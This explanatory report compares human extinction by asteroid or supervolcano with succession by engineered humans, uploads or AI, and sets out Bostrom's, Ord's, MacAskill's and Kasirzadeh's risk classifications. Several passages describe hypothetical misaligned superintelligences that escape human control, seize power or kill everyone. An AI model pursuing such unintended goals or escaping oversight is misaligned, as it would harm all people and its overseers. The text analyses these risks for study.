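# Human extinction by catastrophe and by succession: asteroids and climate change compared with engineered or artificial successors

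## What extinction, existential risk and succession mean

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Philosophers and scientists who study it usually discuss it together with existential risk, a wider category that includes anything that would permanently ruin the prospects of intelligent life from Earth. Lists of existential risks usually include asteroid impacts, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics alongside artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. These dangers differ in how likely they are, how they would kill, and what they would leave behind. Two imagined futures illustrate the last difference.

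In one future, which this report calls the asteroid future, an asteroid about 10 km across strikes the Earth, everyone dies, and no mind remains on the planet. That size is plausible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, estimates that a body would probably need to be 3 to 10 km across to end human life, and that the asteroid scientists link to the end of the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 km across. Whether an impact on that scale would kill every human is an empirical question, but the example assumes that it would and that no other thinking animal would survive.

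In the machine future, people build intelligent machines that continue after the last human dies. The humans may die out quietly or violently. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes a quiet version, in which computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines and *Homo sapiens* then dwindles until no one is left. In every version, as after the asteroid, no humans remain alive.

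### Risks by scope and intensity

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, described the size of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people at risk. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each of them. Probability is the best current estimate of the chance that the outcome happens. Scope and intensity form a grid of six types of risk, and Bostrom gave an example of each.

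| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but the people it strikes can recover, or at least find ways to live with the damage. A terminal risk either annihilates them or cripples them permanently, so that they lose most of their chance of the sort of life they wanted. Terminal risks therefore include some that leave their victims alive, such as life imprisonment for a person or permanent enslavement for a people.

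Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if it happened, would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious way to meet this definition, but there are others. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories, only one of which consists of sudden extinction. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, counts human extinction as one of three types of existential catastrophe, according to *Human extinction*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

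An existential catastrophe can happen without human extinction. In one of Bostrom's examples, a fundamentalist movement comes to dominate the world and sets up a single government, which uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible. If that government halted progress forever, humans would live on, but the catastrophe would still be existential because they could never become more than the regime permitted.

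Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade as an endurable global risk, along with a world war fought with conventional weapons. He thought both would be extremely horrible, but neither counts as existential, however many people it killed, because humanity could eventually recover. For the ethnic groups that such a regime persecuted, the same ten years might well be terminal, so one event can belong in two cells of the grid, depending on whose fate is in question.

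An existential risk exists wherever people cannot yet be sure that an existential catastrophe, the disaster itself, will not happen. Before the first atomic bomb was detonated, there was some concern that the explosion might start a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counted the detonation as an existential risk, and as the first one humans created, because the disaster had some probability given what was known at the time.

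Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a broader class than *Homo sapiens* that would seem to include intelligent machines built on Earth. The asteroid future meets the definition because no intelligent life is left. In the machine future, intelligent life from Earth survives, so whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on whether that life has lost most of its potential. Knowing that humans had died out would therefore not be enough to tell whether an existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, had occurred.

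### Extinction and pseudoextinction in biology

Torres (2025) notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. That is the sense used above, but Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers give the word "humanity" many wider meanings, with no clear agreement among them. Even in the biological sense, a species can go extinct without anything resembling a mass death.

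In true extinction, a species dies out and leaves no descendants, as the dodo did. Biologists use "pseudoextinction" for a species that ends by turning into another one. *True extinctions, dying out of species, are sometimes difficult to distinguish from pseudoextinctions*, on the website Frozen Evolution, explains how this happens. The typical member of a species changes gradually, until the later animals look so unlike the earlier ones that palaeontologists give them a new name. The old species then vanishes from the fossil record, although its population never died out. Palaeontologists call a species marked off in this way a chronospecies.

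A species can seem to have gone extinct because of how researchers classify fossils. Carr (2026), in *Evolutionary species and chronospecies*, a university teaching page, gives a simple case in which a single lineage changes from form *a* to form *b*. If researchers recognise the connection, they assign both forms to one species. If the fossils in between are missing, they may name two species, and form *a* will seem to have gone extinct.

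The usual example of pseudoextinction is the non-avian dinosaurs. Birds descend from feathered dinosaurs, so one branch of the dinosaur family is still alive, in a form that most people would not call a dinosaur. The example is loose, because many kinds of dinosaur died out without descendants. The textbook definition also concerns a single species, while "non-avian dinosaurs" is a large group with one branch removed. In *The importance of phylogenetic analysis for the assessment of species turnover*, the palaeontologist Archibald (2016) warns against mixing two uses of the word. Some researchers apply it to groups whose name excludes their own descendants, but Archibald keeps it for an ancestral species that disappears as it gives rise to new ones.

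Pseudoextinction in that stricter sense does occur in parts of the fossil record. Archibald studied three groups of mammals that lived in western North America soon after the non-avian dinosaurs died out, and found that almost 25% of the species disappearances in the analysis were pseudoextinctions. He also worked through a hypothetical family tree under different assumptions about how species form. Depending on the assumption, counting every disappearance as a true extinction could overstate the number of extinctions by up to a factor of four. However, the 25% figure covers only three groups, and Frozen Evolution considers true pseudoextinction rather rare in most kinds of organism.

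A mixed case matters more for humans than the pure ones. In a species that lives in several separate populations, one population may gradually change into something new while the others keep the old form and die out at about the same time. Frozen Evolution points out that palaeontologists would probably read the fossils as a pseudoextinction, in which one species gradually turns into the next, even though whole populations died out.

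Writers on human enhancement have borrowed the term "pseudo-extinction". Word Spy, a website that tracks new words, quotes Bill McKibben's book *Enough* (2003), which takes the term from Gregory Stock, an enthusiast for genetic technology. On this account, humans would vanish by "spawning our own successors". They would deliberately and quickly do to themselves what evolution does to a lineage over a very long time.

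### Succession and the three kinds of successor

Succession is the end of *Homo sapiens* while successors continue. A successor is a being that humans made or turned into and that outlasts them. Torres uses the word more loosely, for anything that comes after us. That would include a clever animal that evolved millions of years after the last human died, even though humans had no part in its existence. The narrower sense excludes such animals and covers three kinds of being.

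Genetically altered descendants are the closest to ordinary biology. In Torres's scenario, people alter their own genes, and within one or two generations a new species of "posthumans" appears. Its members might connect their brains to computers and might never die of old age, though accidents and violence could still kill them. Eventually the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. This is nearer to the mixed case than to a textbook pseudoextinction, because one part of the species changes and the rest dies out.

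An uploaded mind, or upload, is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, which emulates the processes of the original network of nerve cells. Bostrom writes that a successful transfer preserves the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. No one can do this today. An upload would have no biological body and no genes to pass on, so biological descent does not apply to it, but it would be more closely tied to a particular human being than any grandchild is.

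Artificial intelligences are the successors in the machine future. People design or train them, and they need not begin as a copy of any human mind. Torres calls them a distinct lineage, and the word "pseudoextinction" hardly fits this case, because the human line ends while a separate line that humans started continues. The successors may still carry much of human culture, such as languages and mathematics.

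Succession is complete only when the last human is dead. Posthumans or machines could live beside unaltered humans for a long time, perhaps for ever, so their arrival does not by itself bring about succession. Torres mentions the phrase "legacy humans" for the people who would share the world with them. Succession may be violent, gradual or chosen. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, might kill everyone in a short time. Because the term "successor" implies no approval, such an AI would be as much a successor as a machine to which people had freely handed over the world.

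Torres uses "final extinction" for the permanent end of *Homo sapiens* with no successors left, as in the asteroid future. "Normative extinction" is the end of *Homo sapiens* with successors that lack something held to matter. The standard example is consciousness. Machines might do research, write music and run cities without any subjective experience. The bare description of the machine future, "they carry on", leaves open whether its machines are conscious.

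### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

People commonly distinguish between dying, which happens over minutes or months, and being dead, the permanent condition that follows. Someone may fear a painful death without dreading no longer existing. Someone else may find the thought of not existing terrible, even if doctors could promise a painless end.

Torres makes the same distinction for a whole species. Going Extinct is the process by which humans disappear. It has a length and a cause, and it may involve any amount of suffering, from the agony of a worldwide plague to almost none. Being Extinct is the state of there being no humans afterwards. Two people who agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad may have different losses in mind. One may be thinking only of the roughly eight billion people the disease would kill, while the other is also thinking of everyone who would never be born.

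The process of Going Extinct and the state of Being Extinct can vary separately. An asteroid strike could leave a planet without humans or successors, but the same could happen if everyone freely decided to have no children and the last generation died peacefully in old age. These processes would be utterly different but would end in the same state. Succession could also happen in very different ways. Machines might exterminate humanity in a week, or they might merely be running things while birth rates fell for two centuries.

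The asteroid and machine futures may therefore differ in how humans go extinct, but they would not if the machines killed everyone as quickly and painfully as the asteroid would. The state that follows always differs, even though Being Extinct means there are no humans in either future. The asteroid leaves no minds on Earth, whereas the machine takeover leaves active beings that humans made, whether or not they feel anything.

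## How existential risks are classified and where successors fall

Researchers have classified existential risks by what causes them, how the harm spreads, and what remains afterwards. An asteroid impact is easy to place in any of these schemes, but an AI that kills everyone and continues to exist is harder to place. Superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, appears twice in the best-known list.

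### Bostrom's four kinds of ending

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks by outcome into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, a fairly sudden disaster wipes out all intelligent life that originated on Earth. In a crunch, humans live on but can never develop into "posthumanity", the more capable beings that advanced technology might make possible. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but achieves very little of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value.

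The four categories differ in who is left. A bang leaves no one, a crunch leaves humans, and a shriek or a whimper leaves posthumans whose world falls far short of what it could have been. A posthuman world that went well would fall into none of these categories, even if it included no unaltered *Homo sapiens*.

Bostrom acknowledged that identifying a shriek requires first deciding what is desirable. Many people alive today would like to avoid dying and to become posthuman. Suppose that a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible. Then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died by then without a breakthrough in extending or preserving life. Bostrom did not try to settle whether that supposition is right.

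### Why superintelligence appears twice

Bostrom's list of bangs has eleven entries, ranked roughly from most to least likely, in his view, to end Earth-originating intelligent life. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and assigned no probabilities. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. Asteroid or comet impact is tenth, and runaway global warming, in which warming feeds on itself as may have happened on Venus, is last. Neither asteroid or comet impact nor runaway warming has an entry in his other lists.

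Bostrom lists superintelligence a second time, under shrieks, as "flawed superintelligence". In both entries, people build a very powerful machine and give it the wrong goals. In the bang, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, the machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals, producing a posthuman world with only a little of the value it might have had. The two cases could be identical until the machine gains power, but they differ in what it does next and what sort of world results.

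An asteroid that kills everyone has only one possible classification, because it leaves nothing behind whose actions could affect the outcome. A smaller impact might spare some people, and Bostrom noted that survivors of a cataclysm might never rebuild, which would be a crunch. The classification would then depend on how humans fare, whereas with superintelligence it depends on what a nonhuman being does.

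The calculating-device case also fits poorly with Bostrom's definition of a bang. If intelligent machines built on Earth count as Earth-originating intelligent life, the case is not a bang, because the machine survives. It is a bang only if the machine is not "life" in the relevant sense, or if it later ceases to exist too. Bostrom does not resolve this in the 2002 list.

Other successors appear among the shrieks and crunches. The first shriek listed is an uploaded mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else and then stops others from uploading. Bostrom counted this as a shriek, even though the successor began as a human mind, because one selfish person's preferences would shape the whole posthuman world. The crunches include a biological successor, a less intelligent but more fertile species that humans might evolve into, though Bostrom thought human evolution was much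 too slow for this to matter.

The main whimper scenario is competition among uploads and machine intelligences. They could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve far faster than humans. Those that spent resources on play, or on anything else that did not help them compete, would lose ground to those that didn't. The winners might do none of the things people value, and might not be conscious. Bostrom thought that preventing this could require a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton. One of his examples was a friendly superintelligence, so superintelligence might prevent a whimper, though it could also cause a bang or a shriek.

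### The revised classes

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) replaced the four categories with classes based on technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest levels it could feasibly reach.

- **Human extinction:** humanity ends before reaching technological maturity.
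- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it. Civilisation may collapse for good, level off, or go through one collapse after another.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that no one can put right.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

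In these definitions, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom chose this wider sense because he saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth valuing. A change that left people unable to interbreed with present-day humans would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. The class "human extinction" therefore excludes some futures in which *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. A superintelligent machine civilisation could even count as technologically mature.

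Bostrom's class of flawed realisation includes one version of the machine future. In this version, the standard case of normative extinction, the machines lack consciousness, so arguably no one is there to enjoy a rich and capable world. The class also includes futures with fewer conscious minds than there could have been, futures with vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they could have been, and futures full of happy minds that lack some other crucial good.

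The new scheme also reclassifies competition among machine intelligences. In 2002 Bostrom classed it as a whimper, a decline that follows the rise of a posthuman civilisation. In the later paper he classes it as a form of flawed realisation that he calls "ephemeral", because the civilisation has a defect from the start that dooms it to decay. The imagined history can be much the same in both cases, but in the revised classification Bostrom traces the failure to how the successors came to power.

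### MacAskill on survival and trajectory

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished two ways people today can affect the very long run. They can help ensure that civilisation survives, or they can improve its trajectory, meaning how good it is for as long as it lasts. Asteroids and engineered pathogens belong under survival. MacAskill discussed AI takeover mainly under trajectory, along with other ways one set of values could become entrenched for a very long time.

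His reason was that machines could take control of civilisation and keep it going even if they had killed every human. In this scheme, a takeover by misaligned AI is therefore more like a permanent world dictatorship than an asteroid impact.

This placement does not make a takeover less serious. The deaths it caused would matter as much as deaths from an asteroid impact, and a civilisation with terrible values might be worse than none. But while it may be enough to know what humans would otherwise have achieved to judge the loss from an asteroid, judging the loss from a takeover also requires knowing what the machines value and whether anything matters to them.

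### Sorting by origin, by spread and by speed

One of the two classifications in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) groups risks by origin into natural risks, risks that humans already create, and risks from future technology. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, lists nuclear weapons and climate change among the book's current risks, and pandemics and artificial intelligence among its future ones. Grouping by origin helps in estimating probabilities, because humans have a long record of surviving natural hazards and no record with machines that do not yet exist. It is little help in identifying successors, because it puts an engineered virus and a misaligned AI together under future technology, although only the AI could outlast its victims.

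Ord also classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future in which the world becomes stuck: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A civilisation of unconscious machines seems to fit the first and third descriptions, since it has no humans and, on many views, no value. Flourishing successors are even harder to classify. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Whether flourishing machines would fulfil that potential or replace it depends on whether "humanity" includes them.

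Some researchers have focused more on how a catastrophe would unfold. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed analysing each scenario in three parts: the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit that harm. A system is critical if its disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. For a large asteroid, people lack the technology to deflect it, the impact throws up dust that spreads worldwide, and the dust blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply.

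This approach can show that the same defence would work against dangers with different causes. Avin and colleagues point out that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all darken the sky and cause mass starvation. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help against all three, so they may deserve more attention than any one danger would justify. The third part of the analysis makes finer distinctions. A pandemic that began because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases needs a different remedy from one that began with a laboratory accident, even if the germ spreads the same way.

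Avin and colleagues include artificial intelligence among their eight scenarios, but as a weapon, alongside nuclear war and a bioengineered pathogen. Their framework is meant to help people prevent global catastrophes, which could kill a large part of the population without killing everyone. For that purpose, it hardly matters who would succeed humans. The framework would classify a machine that killed everyone and then shut down the same way as one that went on to build cities, provided that both attacked the same systems by the same means.

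Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, further divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative types. On the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence that escapes human control. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that add up to something bad. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up and interact. AI systems might spread false information, help criminals attack computer networks and put many people out of work, which would each weaken the institutions that help societies recover. Eventually a modest shock could set off a chain of failures and an irreversible collapse.

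Bostrom's category of whimpers includes slow catastrophes, but only ones that begin after a posthuman civilisation has appeared. Kasirzadeh's slow route starts with harms that researchers usually treat as ordinary social problems, and it doesn't require superintelligence. It may also leave no successor. Computers depend on power stations, chip factories and people to maintain them, so the collapse of civilisation could stop the machines that helped to cause it. AI could therefore cause an existential catastrophe without succeeding humanity, and the result could resemble the aftermath of an asteroid impact more than a machine future.

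### Six hazards in three schemes

The table shows where six hazards fall in both of Bostrom's schemes and in Ord's classification by origin. "Chosen replacement by uploads" means that people freely transfer their minds to computers and the last biological humans die without children. For the first five hazards, the entries in the 2002 column come from Bostrom's own lists and remarks. The other entries come from applying the definitions to each case.

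| Hazard | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2012 | Ord, by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Bang | Human extinction | Natural |
| Runaway warming | Bang | Human extinction | Existing human activity |
| Nuclear war | Bang, or crunch if survivors never rebuild | Human extinction or permanent stagnation | Existing human activity |
| Engineered virus | Bang | Human extinction | Future technology |
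| Misaligned AI | Bang or shriek | Flawed realisation if the machines reach maturity; human extinction if they perish too | Future technology |
| Chosen replacement by uploads | No category if it goes well; otherwise shriek or whimper | No class if it goes well; otherwise most likely flawed realisation | Future technology |

The entries assume a worst case for the first four hazards. For nuclear war, which of the two outcomes applies depends on whether anyone survives and can rebuild. Human survival and recovery don't settle the classification in the last two rows, because *Homo sapiens* could be extinct in both the best and the worst version of replacement by uploads. Only the best version would fall outside Bostrom's categories.

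Succession could be an existential risk even if people freely chose it. In a later paper, Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, the future that looked best could be deeply flawed. People who chose to become uploads could make the same mistake if, for instance, uploads turned out not to be conscious. Bostrom holds that a future can count as an existential risk when people know exactly what will happen but reasonably suspect that it would be terrible. On that view, reasonable doubt about whether uploads are conscious would make the choice an existential risk, even if the uploads were in fact conscious and happy.

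### The objection that the schemes assume what is valuable

*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's classification builds in disputed views about value and gives readers little chance to question them. The chapter blames the format for this, because a list of dangers is quick to read and sounds like an official briefing.

Some critics object that the threshold for existential risk excludes genocides, world wars and the enslavement of whole peoples. They think this comes close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples for the sake of a tidy definition. They also argue that genocide does meet the definition, because its perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth, which limits what humanity can become. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have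 already endured the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that many others now dread from climate change.

The critics also object to the idea that staying human would be a failure. Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. But he would count a future in which humans lived on contentedly and never became posthuman as a crunch, which is a type of existential disaster, so it would not be okay. *Endgame Philosophy* answers that technology is only one measure of human achievement. People who admire the cave paintings at Lascaux do not usually think of the painters as stuck at a lower level.

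Bostrom had answered some of this before the book appeared. He wrote in 2002 that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. In the later paper, he grants that existential risk is partly an evaluative notion. Human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a judgement about value. He compares the concept with democracy, since no value judgement is needed to see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but harder cases may require one. He considers some value judgements hardly controversial, for example that it would be a dismal failure for a small population to live miserably in a ruined environment while powerful technology lay unused.

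Bostrom also denies that an existential catastrophe is bad by definition. He says that some premature extinctions might be fairly benign according to some theories of value, and that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. This reply is convincing for the two classes he labels evaluative, because he makes the value judgement explicit. It is also compatible with the view that genocide is among the worst things people can do, however it is classified. It is harder to settle whether the loss of one people drastically curtails humanity's potential, since the answer depends on what one thinks that potential consists of.

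The reply is weaker on permanent stagnation. Whether a civilisation has reached technological maturity is a factual question, but using maturity as the standard for every future is a value judgement. Bostrom justifies it on the grounds that mature technology could allow astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Someone who sees no loss in those lives never beginning has little reason to classify a stable, contented human world as the same kind of disaster as an asteroid strike.

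Even the class of extinctions rests on a value judgement, as Bostrom said more explicitly in 2002. He wrote that the definition of a bang implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If not existing were better, he thought, a collective decision to stop having children should not count as an existential disaster. A scheme without such assumptions could still record who died and what survived, but it would have to group a world of happy uploads with a world of unconscious machines.

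## Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the natural rate of extinction

Craters, ash layers and fossils show roughly how often large natural disasters strike, and telescopes can find many asteroids long before an impact. *Homo sapiens* has also survived for at least 200,000 years, which would have been very unlikely if the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were high.

### How a large impact kills

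The best-studied impact, linked to the end of the dinosaurs, occurred about 66 million years ago in what is now Mexico. It left the Chicxulub crater, about 200 km across, and probably triggered the loss of around 75% of all species (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, 2025). The blast killed whatever was nearby, and wildfires may have spread much further, but researchers usually attribute most of the extinctions to the loss of sunlight.

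The impact produced fine rock dust, sulfate droplets from vaporised sulfur-bearing minerals, and soot from burned carbon-rich rock. Particles that reach the upper atmosphere can stay there for years because no rain washes them out. The particles spread around the planet, stopped photosynthesis and caused an "impact winter" that lasted years or decades. Rodiouchkina and colleagues cite two climate models, one with 14 °C of global cooling in the first four years and the other with 24 °C in the first year and a half. A similar impact today would make harvests fail worldwide for years.

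Researchers disagree about which particles did the most damage. Rodiouchkina and colleagues measured sulfur in the debris layer at sites around the world and used its isotopes to distinguish the impact's sulfur from sulfur already in the local rock. They estimated that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes, roughly a fifth of the leading computer estimate, which suggests a milder winter. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, blame soot from the oil-rich ground that the asteroid hit. If they are right, the same asteroid might have killed far fewer species if it had landed elsewhere. But in one of the models that Rodiouchkina and colleagues cite, the main cause of the shutdown of photosynthesis was dust, which an impact on almost any land would produce.

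### How large and how often

An asteroid 1 km across would have global effects, according to the European Space Agency's page *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, but these would still fall far short of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites research suggesting that impacts of about 1 km might not even cause a global catastrophe, and that impacts that could severely disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once in 15 million years.

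Scholars disagree about whether even a 10 km asteroid would kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, reports Ord's view that humanity might survive but that the risk of extinction would be high. Other scholars expect some populations to survive. Ord considers the risk lower for asteroids between 1 and 10 km across but does not rule out extinction.

| Diameter | About one impact every | Likely harm |
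|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 11,000 years | Regional devastation |
| 1 km | 500,000 to 700,000 years | Global effects, extinction unlikely |
| 5 km | 6 million years | Severe global disruption, extinction possible |
| 10 km | 140 million to 2 billion years | High risk of human extinction |

The first row comes from *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), which simulated five million asteroid orbits and found that three ended in a collision with Earth. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few collisions. Two would have implied an impact every 17,000 years, and four would have implied one every 8,000 years.

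The last row gives a range because studies disagree about how often large asteroids hit Earth. Earlier studies put the rate at about seven impacts per billion years, but Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, argue for between 0.5 and 1. Sunlight warms an asteroid, and the heat it gives off pushes it slightly. This push moves small asteroids much more than large ones, and it carries many of them to a part of the asteroid belt from which the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn can send them towards Earth. Large asteroids mostly leave the belt by other routes and are about half as likely to hit Earth as small ones. Nesvorný and Roig think earlier researchers were wrong to apply the odds for small asteroids to large ones. At the lower rate, the chance of an impact this large in the past 66 million years was only about 3% to 6%, so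 either Chicxulub was a rare event or the rate is somewhat higher.

### Finding asteroids and pushing them aside

By August 2025, astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across and estimated that about 50 remained (NASA, *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025*, 2025). The search is therefore about 95% complete. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (Tricarico, 2016) gives almost the same total, 920. Astronomers knew of only about 200 in 1998, when the US Congress ordered a full search (Astronomy, 2025).

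The search has sharply reduced the estimated risk. Based on the long-run rate alone, the chance of an asteroid of 1 km or more hitting Earth in any century would be about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 7,000. No known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives Ord's figure for the coming century as 1 in 120,000, which is about what one would expect if the search had ruled out 95% of the risk.

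The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. According to NASA, astronomers have found 11,373 of those over 140 m, or roughly 45%, and about 14,000 remain to be found. Congress had set a target of 90% by 2020.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was smaller still. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and by late January 2025 they put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 above 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network then sent the United Nations its first formal warning (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1% in February before further observations ruled out an impact. Such a rise is common because, as astronomers narrow down an asteroid's possible paths, those that hit Earth can make up a growing share of the remaining ones until a better measurement excludes them. The Moon also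 seemed to be at risk for a while, until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled that out.

Feller (2026), in *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032*, gives the width of asteroid 2024 YR4 as 174 to 220 feet (53 to 67 m). It was large enough to devastate a city, but no one thought it could end the species. An asteroid that size couldn't raise enough dust to darken the whole planet. A 10 km asteroid has millions of times its volume.

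NASA has shown that a spacecraft can move an asteroid. In September 2022, its DART mission crashed a craft weighing about 570 kg into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 m across that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by 33 minutes, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). Even a slight change in speed can make an asteroid on course for Earth miss if the push comes years in advance.

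ESA's Hera spacecraft has since reached Dimorphos to study the damage. *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a stadium-sized crater and an asteroid that now tumbles chaotically. Hera will also measure the asteroid's mass, which researchers need to work out how efficiently the crash transferred momentum and how other asteroids might respond.

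DART proved the method on one small asteroid, Dimorphos, but no one has a spacecraft ready to repeat it. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, warned of thousands of untracked asteroids that could destroy cities, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that humanity currently had no way to deflect them. A 10 km asteroid has about 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so it would be much harder to move.

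### Supervolcanoes and the Toba eruption

A supervolcanic eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Ash buries the surrounding region, but the worldwide danger comes from sulfur gases, which form sulfate droplets high in the atmosphere and dim sunlight, as they do after an asteroid impact. This could cause a "volcanic winter" and failed harvests far from the volcano.

Estimates of how often supervolcanic eruptions happen differ widely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one estimate of every 1.1 million years and a newer one of every 17,000 years. For eruptions as large as the one at Toba, in what is now Indonesia, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million years.

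The eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Some researchers have argued that the human population collapsed at about the same time, leaving a genetic bottleneck, in which all later humans descend from relatively few people. If the eruption caused the collapse, it may have brought humans close to extinction.

Later evidence makes a near-extinction seem unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite climate records that show no severe volcanic winter in Africa, although these records average conditions over decades and could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery. They also cite archaeological sites in South Africa where people thrived before and after the eruption. Most other great apes show no bottleneck from that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists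 doubt any single eruption could kill everyone.

Flood basalts, vast eruptions of lava that can last hundreds of thousands of years, are a more plausible threat. Researchers link them to three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they begin only about once every 20 to 30 million years.

### From mass death to extinction

A disaster that killed 99.9% of the world's eight billion people would still leave eight million alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

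The last survivors of a catastrophe may be harder to kill than the first billions, because fewer people would share the stored food. If the world had enough to feed everyone for four months, the same stock would feed 1% of the population for more than thirty years, ignoring spoilage. In practice much of it would rot or burn, and survivors might fight over the rest or be unable to reach it. But a few well-supplied refuges, such as islands with good fishing or shelters with large stores, might be enough for humanity to survive an impact winter.

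Enough people would also need to survive for the population to recover. Biologists call the smallest population likely to persist over a given period the minimum viable population. An old rule of thumb in conservation is that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep its genetic diversity in the long run. Some biologists think these figures are much too low, and no single number could cover every situation. Ten thousand people in one fertile valley might do well, but if they were split into 200 isolated bands, disease, accidents or a run of bad harvests might wipe out one band after another.

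Past survivors are an imperfect guide to whether people today would survive a similar catastrophe. The people who lived through Toba had no granaries, but they knew how to live off the land, which most people today do not. After Chicxulub there was much less to eat than after Toba, because nearly all the world's vegetation was gone. Some mammals survived, but they were small and needed far less food than a person does.

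### What 200,000 years of survival imply

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use how long humans have lasted to estimate how high the total natural risk of extinction could be. This estimate includes hazards no one has thought of, which adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss.

Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it *m*. The chance of surviving *t* years is then about exp(−*mt*). If *m* were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−14.3), or about 6 in 10 million. A risk that high is very hard to reconcile with humans' survival. If *m* were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be 1 in 10, so our survival is only modest evidence against a risk of that size.

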